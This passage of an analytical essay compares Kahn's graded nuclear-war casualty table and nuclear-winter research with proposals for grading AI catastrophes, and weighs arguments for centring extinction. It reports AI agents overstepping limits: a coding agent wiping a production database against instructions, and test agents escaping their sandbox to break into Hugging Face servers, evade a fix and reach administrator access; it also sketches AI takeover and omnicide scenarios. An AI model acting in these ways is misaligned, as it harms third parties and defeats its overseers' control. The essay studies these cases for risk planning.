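Nuclear winter also undid some of the distinctions that Kahn had accused the Mainau laureates of ignoring, such as the one between neutral and warring countries. Sagan argued that an attacker might ruin its own harvests even if nobody fired back, and that India, Brazil or Nigeria could collapse even if no bombs fell on them. Kahn's table counts only American dead, so it would not show these effects.

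The most important claim for Kahn's table was that the cooling had a threshold. Sagan's group modelled several dozen wars and found that the effects stayed minor until the smoke reached about 100 million tonnes, then grew rapidly. He put the threshold very roughly at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level against targets such as missile silos. For policy purposes he used a range of 500 to 2,000 warheads. In one of his cases, a war crossed the threshold with less than 1 per cent of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals, all of it used on city centres.

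The model behind this was crude, tracking particles vertically but not horizontally. Sagan allowed that winds and weather might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for example from a cooling of 40°C to one of 30°C. He also listed effects that could make things worse, including sun-heated soot staying in the air longer. He thought human extinction had become possible, but he did not claim to know that it would follow.

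### Soot and famine in later models

Later researchers had better climate models and could also estimate the effects on food supplies. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) modelled crops, livestock and fisheries after six hypothetical wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The smallest was a limited war between India and Pakistan, and the largest was a war between the United States and Russia. They estimated that, if international food trade stopped, about 255 million people would starve by the end of the second year with 5 million tonnes of soot, about 2.5 billion with 47 million tonnes and more than 5 billion with 150 million tonnes. The explosions themselves would kill about 27 million people in the smallest war and 360 million in the largest.

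Famine would thus kill several times as many people as the bombs, most of them in countries that had taken no part in the war. Famine deaths rise with the amount of soot without much of a sudden jump, at roughly 50 million per million tonnes in both the 5-million and the 47-million-tonne wars. The rate falls to about 35 million in the largest war, presumably because fewer people are left to starve. This pattern is closer to Kahn's table than to Sagan's threshold. The deaths also begin with much less smoke, since 5 million tonnes is a twentieth of what Sagan thought necessary. The two figures are not strictly comparable, however, because his was for smoke in the lower atmosphere, which rain removes sooner.

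Even if starvation rises steadily, there could still be a threshold beyond which governments and economies break down. The model estimates how many people the remaining food could support, but not whether a country that has lost a third of its people to hunger would keep its railways running.

The amount of soot is the least certain part of the link between nuclear war and famine. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the climate for long. Robock and colleagues objected that the simulation had used a suburban landscape with too little to burn, unlike a dense South Asian city. Whether such a war leads to a global famine or a regional disaster depends on how much fuel a city holds and whether its fires would merge into a firestorm. In 2025,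 the US National Academies reviewed each stage from the choice of targets to the effects on society in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, and found large uncertainties and missing data.

Newer work on the consequences does not settle this. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations of wars with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. These simulations start with the soot already in the air, so they can show what a given amount would do but not whether a war would put that much there.

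### Whether nuclear winter refutes the table

Critics of Kahn can say that a mechanism nobody had thought of invalidated the rows for the larger wars in his table. His method was to list the effects of a war, estimate each one and show that the country could bear the total. For more than twenty years after his book, the list lacked the effect that might kill the most people. More careful estimates of strontium in milk would not have revealed the omission, and Kahn's margin of safety allowed only for errors in known quantities. Any such table has the same weakness, because it includes only the mechanisms its author knows about.

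Sagan added that effects overlooked in studies of nuclear war had almost always turned out to make matters worse. If so, planners should treat every grade as a lower bound. But strontium, Kahn's own example, turned out to be a smaller problem than scientists would have predicted. Similarly, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences might have been too alarmist about the ozone layer. The next surprise is therefore less certain to be a bad one than Sagan implied, though overlooking a famine matters more than overestimating strontium.

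Defenders of grading can reply that nuclear winter supports their case, because it means that two wars with similar numbers of immediate deaths could end very differently depending on whether they burned cities. A government that accepts this difference, instead of regarding all nuclear war as the end of the world, has a reason to keep weapons away from cities, store food for more than a fortnight and reduce its arsenal. Sagan himself wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals below the level that could set off a nuclear winter, a recommendation that makes sense only if smaller wars are different from larger ones.

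The defenders' reply justifies grading catastrophes, but not Kahn's particular grades. The newer grades depend on soot and food as well as on American deaths, and they include countries that his table left out. They may also create a danger that Sagan recognized. Some leaders who believe they know where the threshold is might plan a war that stays just below it, hoping that the victim would not dare to cross it by retaliating. Sagan thought this was a bad gamble because nobody could predict the response. The uncertainty about soot makes it worse, since a war planned to stay below the threshold might exceed it.

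## The case for grading AI catastrophes

People who want to grade AI catastrophes make much the same argument that Kahn made about wars. Blackouts, epidemics, economic collapses and wars all fall between a chatbot deleting someone's files and an AI system killing everyone, and governments already know something about preparing for them. When officials call everything in this range "loss of control", sceptics can cite the deleted files to dismiss the risk, and pessimists can conclude from the prospect of extinction that planning is useless.

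*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety group Apollo Research, is a detailed attempt to divide up that range. They found that even two definitions of loss of control with wide expert backing conflict. The International AI Safety Report limits the term to situations with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In one recent incident, a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. That could fit the EU definition but does not fit the report's, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues fear that without agreed grades, people will raise false alarms over small failures and overlook the early signs of large ones.

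### Severity, persistence and three grades

The taxonomy has two axes, severity (the extent of the harm) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Persistence depends on both the AI system and whatever it has started. If an AI system helped release a virus, switching off the system would prevent further releases but would not slow the epidemic.

Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall. Interrupting the harm doesn't include repairing the damage already done, so persistence differs from Kahn's recuperation time, which measures how long that repair takes. A blackout that engineers end in an hour might ruin factories that take years to repair, while one that lasts for months might leave every factory intact.

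The mildest grade, Deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Stix and colleagues put the wiped database here, along with a shopping agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They don't count Deviations as loss of control, though they think some may be early warnings of it. Bounded Loss of Control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict Loss of Control covers irreversible events of the greatest possible severity, chiefly human extinction.

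Stix and colleagues took the boundary between Deviation and Bounded Loss of Control from American disaster planning. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment, which set thresholds for incidents that matter to the whole country. An earthquake or a flood qualified if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses, while the threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adopted the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They set the upper boundary at existential catastrophe, but they found no numerical definition of it in the literature, so they drew that line only as an illustration.

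### Twelve scenarios and their prices

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to see where loss-of-control scenarios fall. They kept passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a particular outcome and that met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. This gave them 40 scenarios, and 12 remained after they dropped those whose outcomes were too vague to price.

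They needed prices because they used economic impact as a proxy for both axes. Worse disasters usually cost more, and studies of blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises suggest that longer ones do too. They converted each estimate to a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase adds about 7 points, and the $1.4 billion boundary falls at 62. The scores below come from putting their cost estimates into this formula.

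| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals money and bribes people to approve its work | "Billions of dollars" in the story | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant gradually makes Americans more anxious | One year's medical costs | $6.3 billion | 66 | Bounded |
| Systems running power grids cause long blackouts | Electricity not delivered in the US and EU over three months | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
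| AI-directed American and Chinese forces slide into conflict | Estimates of the economic cost of a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| A security system locks people out of hospitals, ports and banks | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
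| People shut down a runaway automated economy, with decades of hardship | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | Death of 25 to 35% of humanity, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of the world's total wealth and an earlier estimate of the cost of extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

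Eight of the twelve scenarios fall in the middle grade, which is the best support the taxonomy offers for grading. Writers who describe a loss of control concretely enough to price it mostly describe something humanity would survive. But this count only describes what people have written, so it shouldn't be read as two-to-one odds of a middle-grade outcome. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities. They also point out that extinction is unusually easy to price, so their method may overrepresent it. The 28 scenarios they could not price might be spread differently across the grades.

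Many of the dollar estimates are rough. The estimate for the security system is the average of $1.3 trillion, based on Hurricane Sandy, and $25.4 trillion, based on Hurricane Maria's effect on Puerto Rico. The estimate for the runaway economy covers only three years of a hardship that lasts decades in the story, and Stix and colleagues call it extremely conservative. But none of this changes a grade, because even a twentyfold error moves a score by only 9 points, and Bounded Loss of Control covers scores from 62 to almost 100.

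The width of that grade is a bigger problem. Kahn spread seven rows over an 80-fold range of deaths, while Bounded Loss of Control covers a nearly 400,000-fold range of costs. It includes both the theft of $3 billion and a plague that kills more than two billion people. No official could write one plan for both, so anyone who wants to use the grade for planning would first have to divide it further, as Stix and colleagues expect later research to do.

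### What a single price leaves out

Few of the scenarios included enough detail about persistence for Stix and colleagues to put a separate dollar figure on it. They gave each scenario the same figure on both axes, which they thought were roughly equivalent measures for these scenarios. All twelve points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. The graph cannot show a very damaging event that ends within an hour, or a minor one that continues despite every attempt to stop it. Kahn's table had the same weakness because it gave only one recovery time for each death toll.

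The email assistant shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. In the story, years go by before anyone notices that it has made people anxious and distrustful, so it might rank quite high on persistence. But the price put on that harm covers only one year of medical bills, which places it near the bottom of both axes.

Money is also an awkward measure of death. For the lethal virus, Stix and colleagues followed the legal scholar Richard Posner in valuing a life at $50,000. At that value, an AI disaster would have to kill 28,000 people to reach $1.4 billion, so one that killed 20,000 and damaged no property would count as a Deviation, which is too mild a category for so many deaths. American regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million, and at $10 million the boundary would fall at 140 deaths. The graph doesn't show how much the boundary depends on the value assigned to a life.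 Stix and colleagues suggest that later work could measure severity by people's health or wellbeing instead, though they think adapting those methods would take much more research.

At the top of the scale, the plague scores 96 and extinction scores 100. Someone who thinks extinction differs in kind from any smaller loss will not accept a gap of 4 points when 20 points separate the theft from the blackouts.

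The most serious omission is disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues left out because they considered it too uncertain for their method. This is hard to reconcile with their upper boundary, which they describe as the point where humanity completely loses control over its future. Two of their four extinction scenarios come from philosophers, Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith, who were arguing about permanent disempowerment. Dung thinks extinction is its most likely form, and Carlsmith calls extinction one salient route to it. Better estimates would not solve the problem, because the method ranks outcomes by cost and would place a permanent loss of control that cost almost nothing among the Deviations.

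### Grading by what survives, or by what went wrong

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid that problem by asking what survives a disaster instead of what it costs. Human survival, enough civilization to build on, and real influence over its direction can vary separately, so a single scale from mild to severe can't represent them. A recoverable catastrophe leaves people with all three, or with a realistic way to regain whichever they lost. If two catastrophes did equal immediate damage but only one destroyed the knowledge and cooperation needed for rebuilding, they would belong in different categories, even though a price based on that damage would be the same for both.

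Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis traces how a disaster could get from its beginning to a permanent outcome. In the version that passes through a catastrophe, a hazardous use or behaviour of AI must have real effects, those effects must spread, and attempts to stop them must fail. The damage must reach the scale of a whole civilization, efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left must then fail, and the loss must become permanent. Some of these steps may happen together, and a disaster may enter the sequence partway through. Sienicki and Sienicki want a separate argument for every step. They borrow the phrase "failure mode" from engineering but, unlike engineers, do not score the failures.

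A hypothetical example shows why such a sequence favours grading. Suppose a hazardous beginning has to pass through six steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of reaching a civilization-scale catastrophe after four steps is 1 in 16, and the chance of reaching a permanent outcome after all six is 1 in 64. Three quarters of the catastrophes would therefore be recoverable. Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of a permanent outcome, so a measure that keeps ordinary blackouts from spreading might also make extinction less likely.

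But the later steps could be much more likely than this. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the institutions that would stop a dangerous system may also be the ones that would organize a recovery. If a catastrophe happened because those institutions had failed, the odds of recovery would already be poor. Gradual disempowerment would not follow this sequence, because it doesn't have to include a catastrophe.

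In 2018, well before either of these works, Turchin and Denkenberger classified AI catastrophes by cause. They considered how powerful the AI would be, from systems that do one kind of task well to systems that run the world, and whose actions would be responsible. A disaster might begin with a wrong command to an army of robots, a terrorist's drones, a company that took a risk on an untested system, or a cold war between two powerful AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger reasoned that an AI's power roughly indicates how long people have to prepare, and that the source of the danger shows whom preventive measures should target. But because they counted only extinction or the end of civilization as catastrophic, their classification does little to separate outcomes.

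Turchin and Denkenberger had proposed a scale of outcomes in another article, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017). They modelled it on the Torino scale for asteroids and assigned each danger one of six colours, from white to purple. Each colour corresponds to a response, from doing nothing to putting the economy on a war footing. Their sizes of disaster range from the death of more than a billion people, through the collapse of civilization and human extinction, to the end of all life on Earth and beyond. They assigned AI a single colour, red, for all its several dozen scenarios.

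Turchin and Denkenberger treat extinction as the reference point for the whole scale because smaller disasters may lead to it. They guess that any global catastrophe has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that a collapse of civilization has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. They also quote the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that nobody would survive a severe nuclear winter at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. That is 100 to 1,000 times lower than their 1 per cent. They justify a higher figure by arguing that one disaster can set off another, which is reasonable but doesn't establish any particular number.

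They also make a point that counts against grading. They think the public and policymakers would react similarly to a catastrophe whether or not anyone survived, since either kind would threaten the decision-makers' own lives and call for similar prevention. They may well be right about prevention, but they also guess that as many as 99 in 100 global catastrophes would leave survivors, who would need food, medicine and some kind of government.

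### Legal definitions with a floor and no upper grades

The main laws and codes on advanced AI separate catastrophic harm from lesser harm, but they do not grade catastrophes. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable models, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. New York's legislators first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. They later amended the act to follow California's law closely.

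The EU code of practice treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", but its definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or dollars. Stix and colleagues point out that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. They conclude that the code's drafters probably did not mean to include small failures such as the wiped database, though a literal reading might include them.

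Under the California definition, a disaster that killed 51 people and one that killed half a billion would both be catastrophic. A single threshold is enough for a regulator deciding whether a company must publish a safety plan, but an official deciding how much vaccine to store needs to know how severe a disaster above that threshold could be. American law has a higher category outside AI regulation, in a 2022 federal statute on disaster planning that defines global catastrophic risk by whether an event could significantly harm human civilization worldwide.

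California's $1 billion threshold for property damage is close to the Apollo taxonomy's $1.4 billion boundary. The two are far apart on deaths, because California's threshold is 51 people, while at $50,000 per life the taxonomy's boundary is equivalent to 28,000.

### Placing the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stix and colleagues had published their taxonomy eight months earlier. The placement below applies their axes to the incident, but neither they nor the two companies made it.

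OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some of the usual safeguards turned down. Agents that were stuck on the test escaped their isolated environment and looked for answers on other companies' systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

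The severity appears to have been low. OpenAI's account mentions no deaths or injuries and reports no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, but reported no evidence of wider harm there. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage may have been limited partly because an agent looking for test answers gains nothing by destroying data.

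There is no published total for the cost of the break-in, so its exact score is unknown. A cost of $10 million would score 47, $100 million would score 54 and $1 billion would score 61, all below the boundary at 62. The break-in was therefore a Deviation by severity unless it cost more than $1.4 billion, which seems unlikely.

The incident is harder to call a Deviation when graded on persistence. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and a team inside OpenAI noticed some of this activity within days, but the staff who led the response in July did not know how much it mattered. They opened a security incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software service that the agents had been using. The service was back by 8 July, and the agents found another way out that day. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems and disclosed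 it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorized connection, and by then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs and later deactivated the model mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble.

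The agents were hard to notice, and they got around one repair within a day, but people managed to stop them once they understood what was happening. Stix and colleagues reserve Deviation for events that are simple to stop at little or no cost, which hardly describes this one. It would be fair to rate it low on severity and, on persistence, close to the boundary with Bounded Loss of Control but far from Strict Loss of Control. A single dollar figure for both axes would hide the difference between the two ratings. If the same agents had been searching a hospital's servers, they might have been no harder to stop, but they could have done far more harm.

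Whether the incident counts as a catastrophe also depends on the legal definition. It seems to fall well short of California's threshold for catastrophic harm. It fits the literal EU wording, since people at OpenAI temporarily could not direct their models reliably, but it may not have had the market impact that the code requires for a systemic risk.

The placement is provisional because the evidence is incomplete. A proper severity score would need the full cost to OpenAI, Hugging Face and the other services, and the number of people whose data the agents reached. It would also need to cover what happened to private test data that some agents copied into a public dataset, where other people could have downloaded it. Little independent evidence shows how long the trouble lasted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked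 two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI itself is the main source for what happened inside the company in May and June, and in the last six days before the alarm.

Persistence also depends partly on what the agents would have done in other circumstances. OpenAI stopped the runs after the agents beat one repair, so nobody knows whether they would have beaten a second. It is also unknown how far they would have gone if the alarm on 19 July had failed, or whether they would have tried to keep running if they had learned that OpenAI was about to shut them down.

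## The case for keeping extinction at the centre

People who want to keep extinction at the centre think that most of what matters lies in the four-point gap between the worst plague and extinction on the Apollo scale. Their main argument predates the current worry about AI. It took shape in the nuclear debate of the early 1980s, when several writers asked what would be lost in extinction besides the people alive at the time.

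### The step from 99 to 100 per cent

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which step down is larger, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* recounts. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984, so the first step adds some 4.75 billion deaths and the second adds another 48 million. By deaths alone, the first step is 99 times as large. Parfit expected most people to choose the first step, but he thought the second was larger.

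His reason was that extinction would take away humanity's future, as Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk*. The 48 million survivors of the smaller war could have children, and after some dreadful centuries their descendants might rebuild what the war destroyed and carry on for as long as the Earth stayed habitable. A war that also killed the 48 million would prevent all those later lives.

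In *The fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) had already separated the two losses. He imagined a world in which people lived out their normal lives but could no longer have children, so the species gradually died out. He called the end of the species a "second death", distinct from the deaths of all the people on Earth. A nuclear extinction would cause both at once, and he worried that readers stunned by the billions of deaths would never notice the loss of the species.

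Schell also claimed that even a small risk of extinction differs in kind from every other risk, because all other losses happen within human life and leave somebody to respond to them. He treated the loss as infinite, so any fraction of it was infinite too. But then a one in ten chance of extinction and a one in a billion chance have the same infinite expected loss, and a government can't use the calculation to decide which of two policies is safer. Any project with the faintest chance of preventing extinction would also take priority over every hospital. The argument is usable only with a finite number, which Sagan supplied.

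### Sagan's million

In the same article that explained nuclear winter, Sagan answered people who thought the difference between several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone was only one order of magnitude. If 5 billion people are alive and a war kills 500 million, they are right, because extinction kills ten times as many. Sagan wanted to count the people who would never be born. He assumed that the population stays constant, that people live about 100 years, and that humanity lasts ten million years, roughly the span of a successful species. The sum then runs:

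10 million years ÷ 100 years = 100,000 successive lifetimes

100,000 × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

500 trillion ÷ 500 million war dead = 1 million

Sagan printed only the 500 trillion future people and the ratio of one million. A population of 5 billion and a war that killed 500 million would produce those figures, and both numbers are reasonable, since the world had about 4.7 billion people in 1983. The ratio would be 2.5 million for a war that killed 200 million, and about 450,000 for one that killed 1.1 billion, the highest estimate of immediate deaths he mentioned. His ratio is sound as a rough magnitude, but his assumption that humanity would get its ten million years if it avoided this one war is weaker.

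Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate, quoted in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), is at least 10¹⁶ future lives, twenty times Sagan's total. At that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. Such sums led Bostrom to a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": people acting for the good of humanity should prioritize maximizing the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

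That rule would treat every row of Kahn's table alike. All seven end in recovery, so all seven are OK outcomes, even the one with 160 million dead. Moving a country from the last row to the first would matter under the rule only if it also made a permanent loss less likely. Someone who followed the rule strictly would buy very few shelters, though Bostrom did not claim that nothing else counts.

The rule doesn't single out extinction, though, because permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe too. Sagan's argument also applies beyond extinction. If extinction is so bad because it destroys the future, other ways of permanently losing the future may be nearly as bad.

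Anyone who thinks that never being born harms nobody will also give no weight to Sagan's 500 trillion people, and for them the ratio goes back to ten. Parfit (1984) thought future lives mattered but could not say how much. He spent the last part of his book looking for a "Theory X" that would settle the value of extra lives, and reported that he had not found it. If every extra life worth living adds value without limit, an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, a conclusion he found repugnant. Limiting the value that extra lives can add led him to a different conclusion, which he called absurd.

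But we can make the comparison without a complete theory. Someone who gave each future person a thousandth of the weight of a living one would still find extinction about a thousand times worse than the war that kills 500 million. Ignoring future people altogether is harder to defend. The Cold War argument over whether it was better to be "red than dead" left out what a nuclear war would do to later generations, which McMahan (1986) thought was perhaps its most important fault.

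### What one safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that future people count but still rejects the astronomical sums. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks how much reducing this century's risk would achieve. He begins with a simple model, which he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. It also assumes that extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe, so nothing of value follows one.

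Let V be the expected value of the world. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it has had a century worth v, and it then faces exactly the same prospect again, worth V. Therefore

V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The value of getting through this century is v + V, which works out at v ÷ r. Now a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so

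gain = f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving this century's extinction risk yields the same expected gain whether the risk is large or small, if later centuries carry the same risk. Halving a 20 per cent risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but at 20 per cent a century survival is worth only five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2 per cent risk raises the chance by 1 point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is also half a century. Someone who thinks the danger is ten times greater therefore has no extra reason to reduce it by the same proportion, because the danger also shortens the future that a safer century would protect.

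*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study, treats the risk of extinction as a reason for a society to give less weight to later years, just as the risk of death is a reason for an individual to do so.

The model makes Sagan's ratio much smaller. With 5 billion lifetimes to a century and a 20 per cent risk in each century, the expected number of future people is 20 billion, forty times the death toll of a war that kills 500 million. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is about 5 trillion, and the ratio is about 10,000. To last ten million years, humanity would have to survive 100,000 centuries. A *Summary* of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* explains why even a small change in the total risk over such a period is hard to achieve. For example, lowering the total risk by one percentage point would require at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving the whole ten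 million years, and so a constant risk below about 1 in 22,000 a century.

The value of reducing the risk, f × v, can still be large. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 500 million lifetimes, as much as preventing Sagan's smaller war. Thorstad denies only that the value is always astronomical. A policy that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a two-hundredth of one lifetime, and he thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more than that. So in his model a planner has to estimate how much a policy would reduce the risk, then compare the value of that reduction with what the same money could do about disasters that people survive.

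Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If the value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5v. In the original model, a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five ninths of v.

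A "time of perils", a short dangerous period after which the risk falls to a very low level, can restore the astronomical value. The table gives Thorstad's values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stays at 20 per cent a century until the dangerous period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
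| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

He compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a single weekend but can expect a long life afterwards. She should try very hard to survive the weekend. If the same odds lasted all year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might do better to enjoy the days she had.

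The argument depends on whether the period of high risk will be short or long. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* expected richer and cleverer societies to keep spending more on survival until further safety cost more than it was worth. Thorstad has two main doubts about a more developed version of this idea by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. New technology drives the largest risks, and it won't necessarily slow down as people get richer. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth could be used to push one towards it. Each country also bears only part of a global risk and would like the others to pay for reducing it.

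However, Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for AI: AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance by placing civilization under a single authority able to manage the other risks. Some people who fear extinction by AI expect the first superhuman systems either to destroy humanity or to help protect it from everything else. If that happens within a century, Thorstad's formula makes the one-tenth cut worth about 20 centuries when the later risk is 0.1 per cent, and about 200 when it is 0.01 per cent. His model is therefore a strong reply to people who expect high risk to continue, but a weak one to those who expect a single decisive century. The second group still has to explain why the risk would then stay so low for thousands of years.

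### Asking people about Parfit's three outcomes

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about most people's judgment. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", did not say what the catastrophe was, and had it kill 80 per cent of people instead of 99, so that recovery would be more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and these participants then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

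Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, much as in Schell's example. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth stated that humanity would have a very long and wonderful future if it survived. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction "uniquely bad", meaning that they judged the step from 80 to 100 per cent to be the greater one.

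| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The public samples had 1,251 British and 855 American participants. The student sample had 196, and the last column had 71 people, all of whom had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Most differences from the plain version were statistically significant. The exceptions were the American result for sterility, which narrowly missed significance, and the small change in the last column, where nearly everyone already agreed with Parfit.

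Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterility results fit this, since both versions make the immediate suffering less vivid. The reminder is harder to interpret because it told participants that humanity could recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe, which the plain version did not. Some people may have assumed that civilization would end either way, in which case the first step would be the greater one. Part of the rise from 23 to 50 per cent among British participants may therefore reflect this new information.

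The last version persuaded most people, but it guaranteed recovery and a world without war, crime or sadness, which no one can promise. The experiments show that agreement with Parfit depends heavily on what people expect the survivors' future to be like, but they can't show whether he was right.

Agreeing that extinction is terrible doesn't make people put preventing it first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63 per cent of an American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

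They also tried to change people's minds with a comparison of scale. Before asking how likely extinction must be to deserve top priority, they asked some participants the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. The median answer for extinction fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, so participants responded to the difference in size. But when they had to divide resources between extinction and ordinary problems, their choices hardly changed. A campaigner who relies on Sagan's division may persuade people to accept the arithmetic but do little to change their priorities.

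### A victor that stays

The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the extinction, but there is a separate argument for keeping extinction at the centre that is specific to AI. A nuclear war ends when the warheads run out or somebody surrenders, so Kahn could measure how long recuperation would take afterwards. Fallout decays at a known rate, whatever the survivors do. A hostile AI system that had won would still be there, and it could respond to what the survivors did. If they repaired a power station or began training a rival system, it could stop them.

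An AI system with factories and plenty of time could kill the last scattered survivors of a disaster, either deliberately or by continuing to use up the land and water they need. By contrast, an epidemic may die out before it reaches every island, and soot from a nuclear war eventually falls from the sky.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a version in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots become common household assistants, then gain legal rights and take over most work. They also become the main consumers, so companies serve them instead of people, and human voters become a minority. Solar panels and other machinery earn more than crops, so they gradually replace farms. People protest, and some turn to violence to regain control, but the machines kill them as pests. Most of those left starve within a few years.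 The story is not a forecast, but it shows how a society could lose its means of recovery before most of the deaths occurred.

Not all of their scenarios work this way. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort the cases by whether anyone intended it and, if so, who. In one, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens, and most people die within months. The survivors might have something like Kahn's postwar period, with empty cities and no victorious machine opposing them. In another, automated armies keep fighting while the people they were supposed to defend die out. So whether a postwar period follows depends on the cause of the catastrophe, and can't be inferred from the number of deaths alone.

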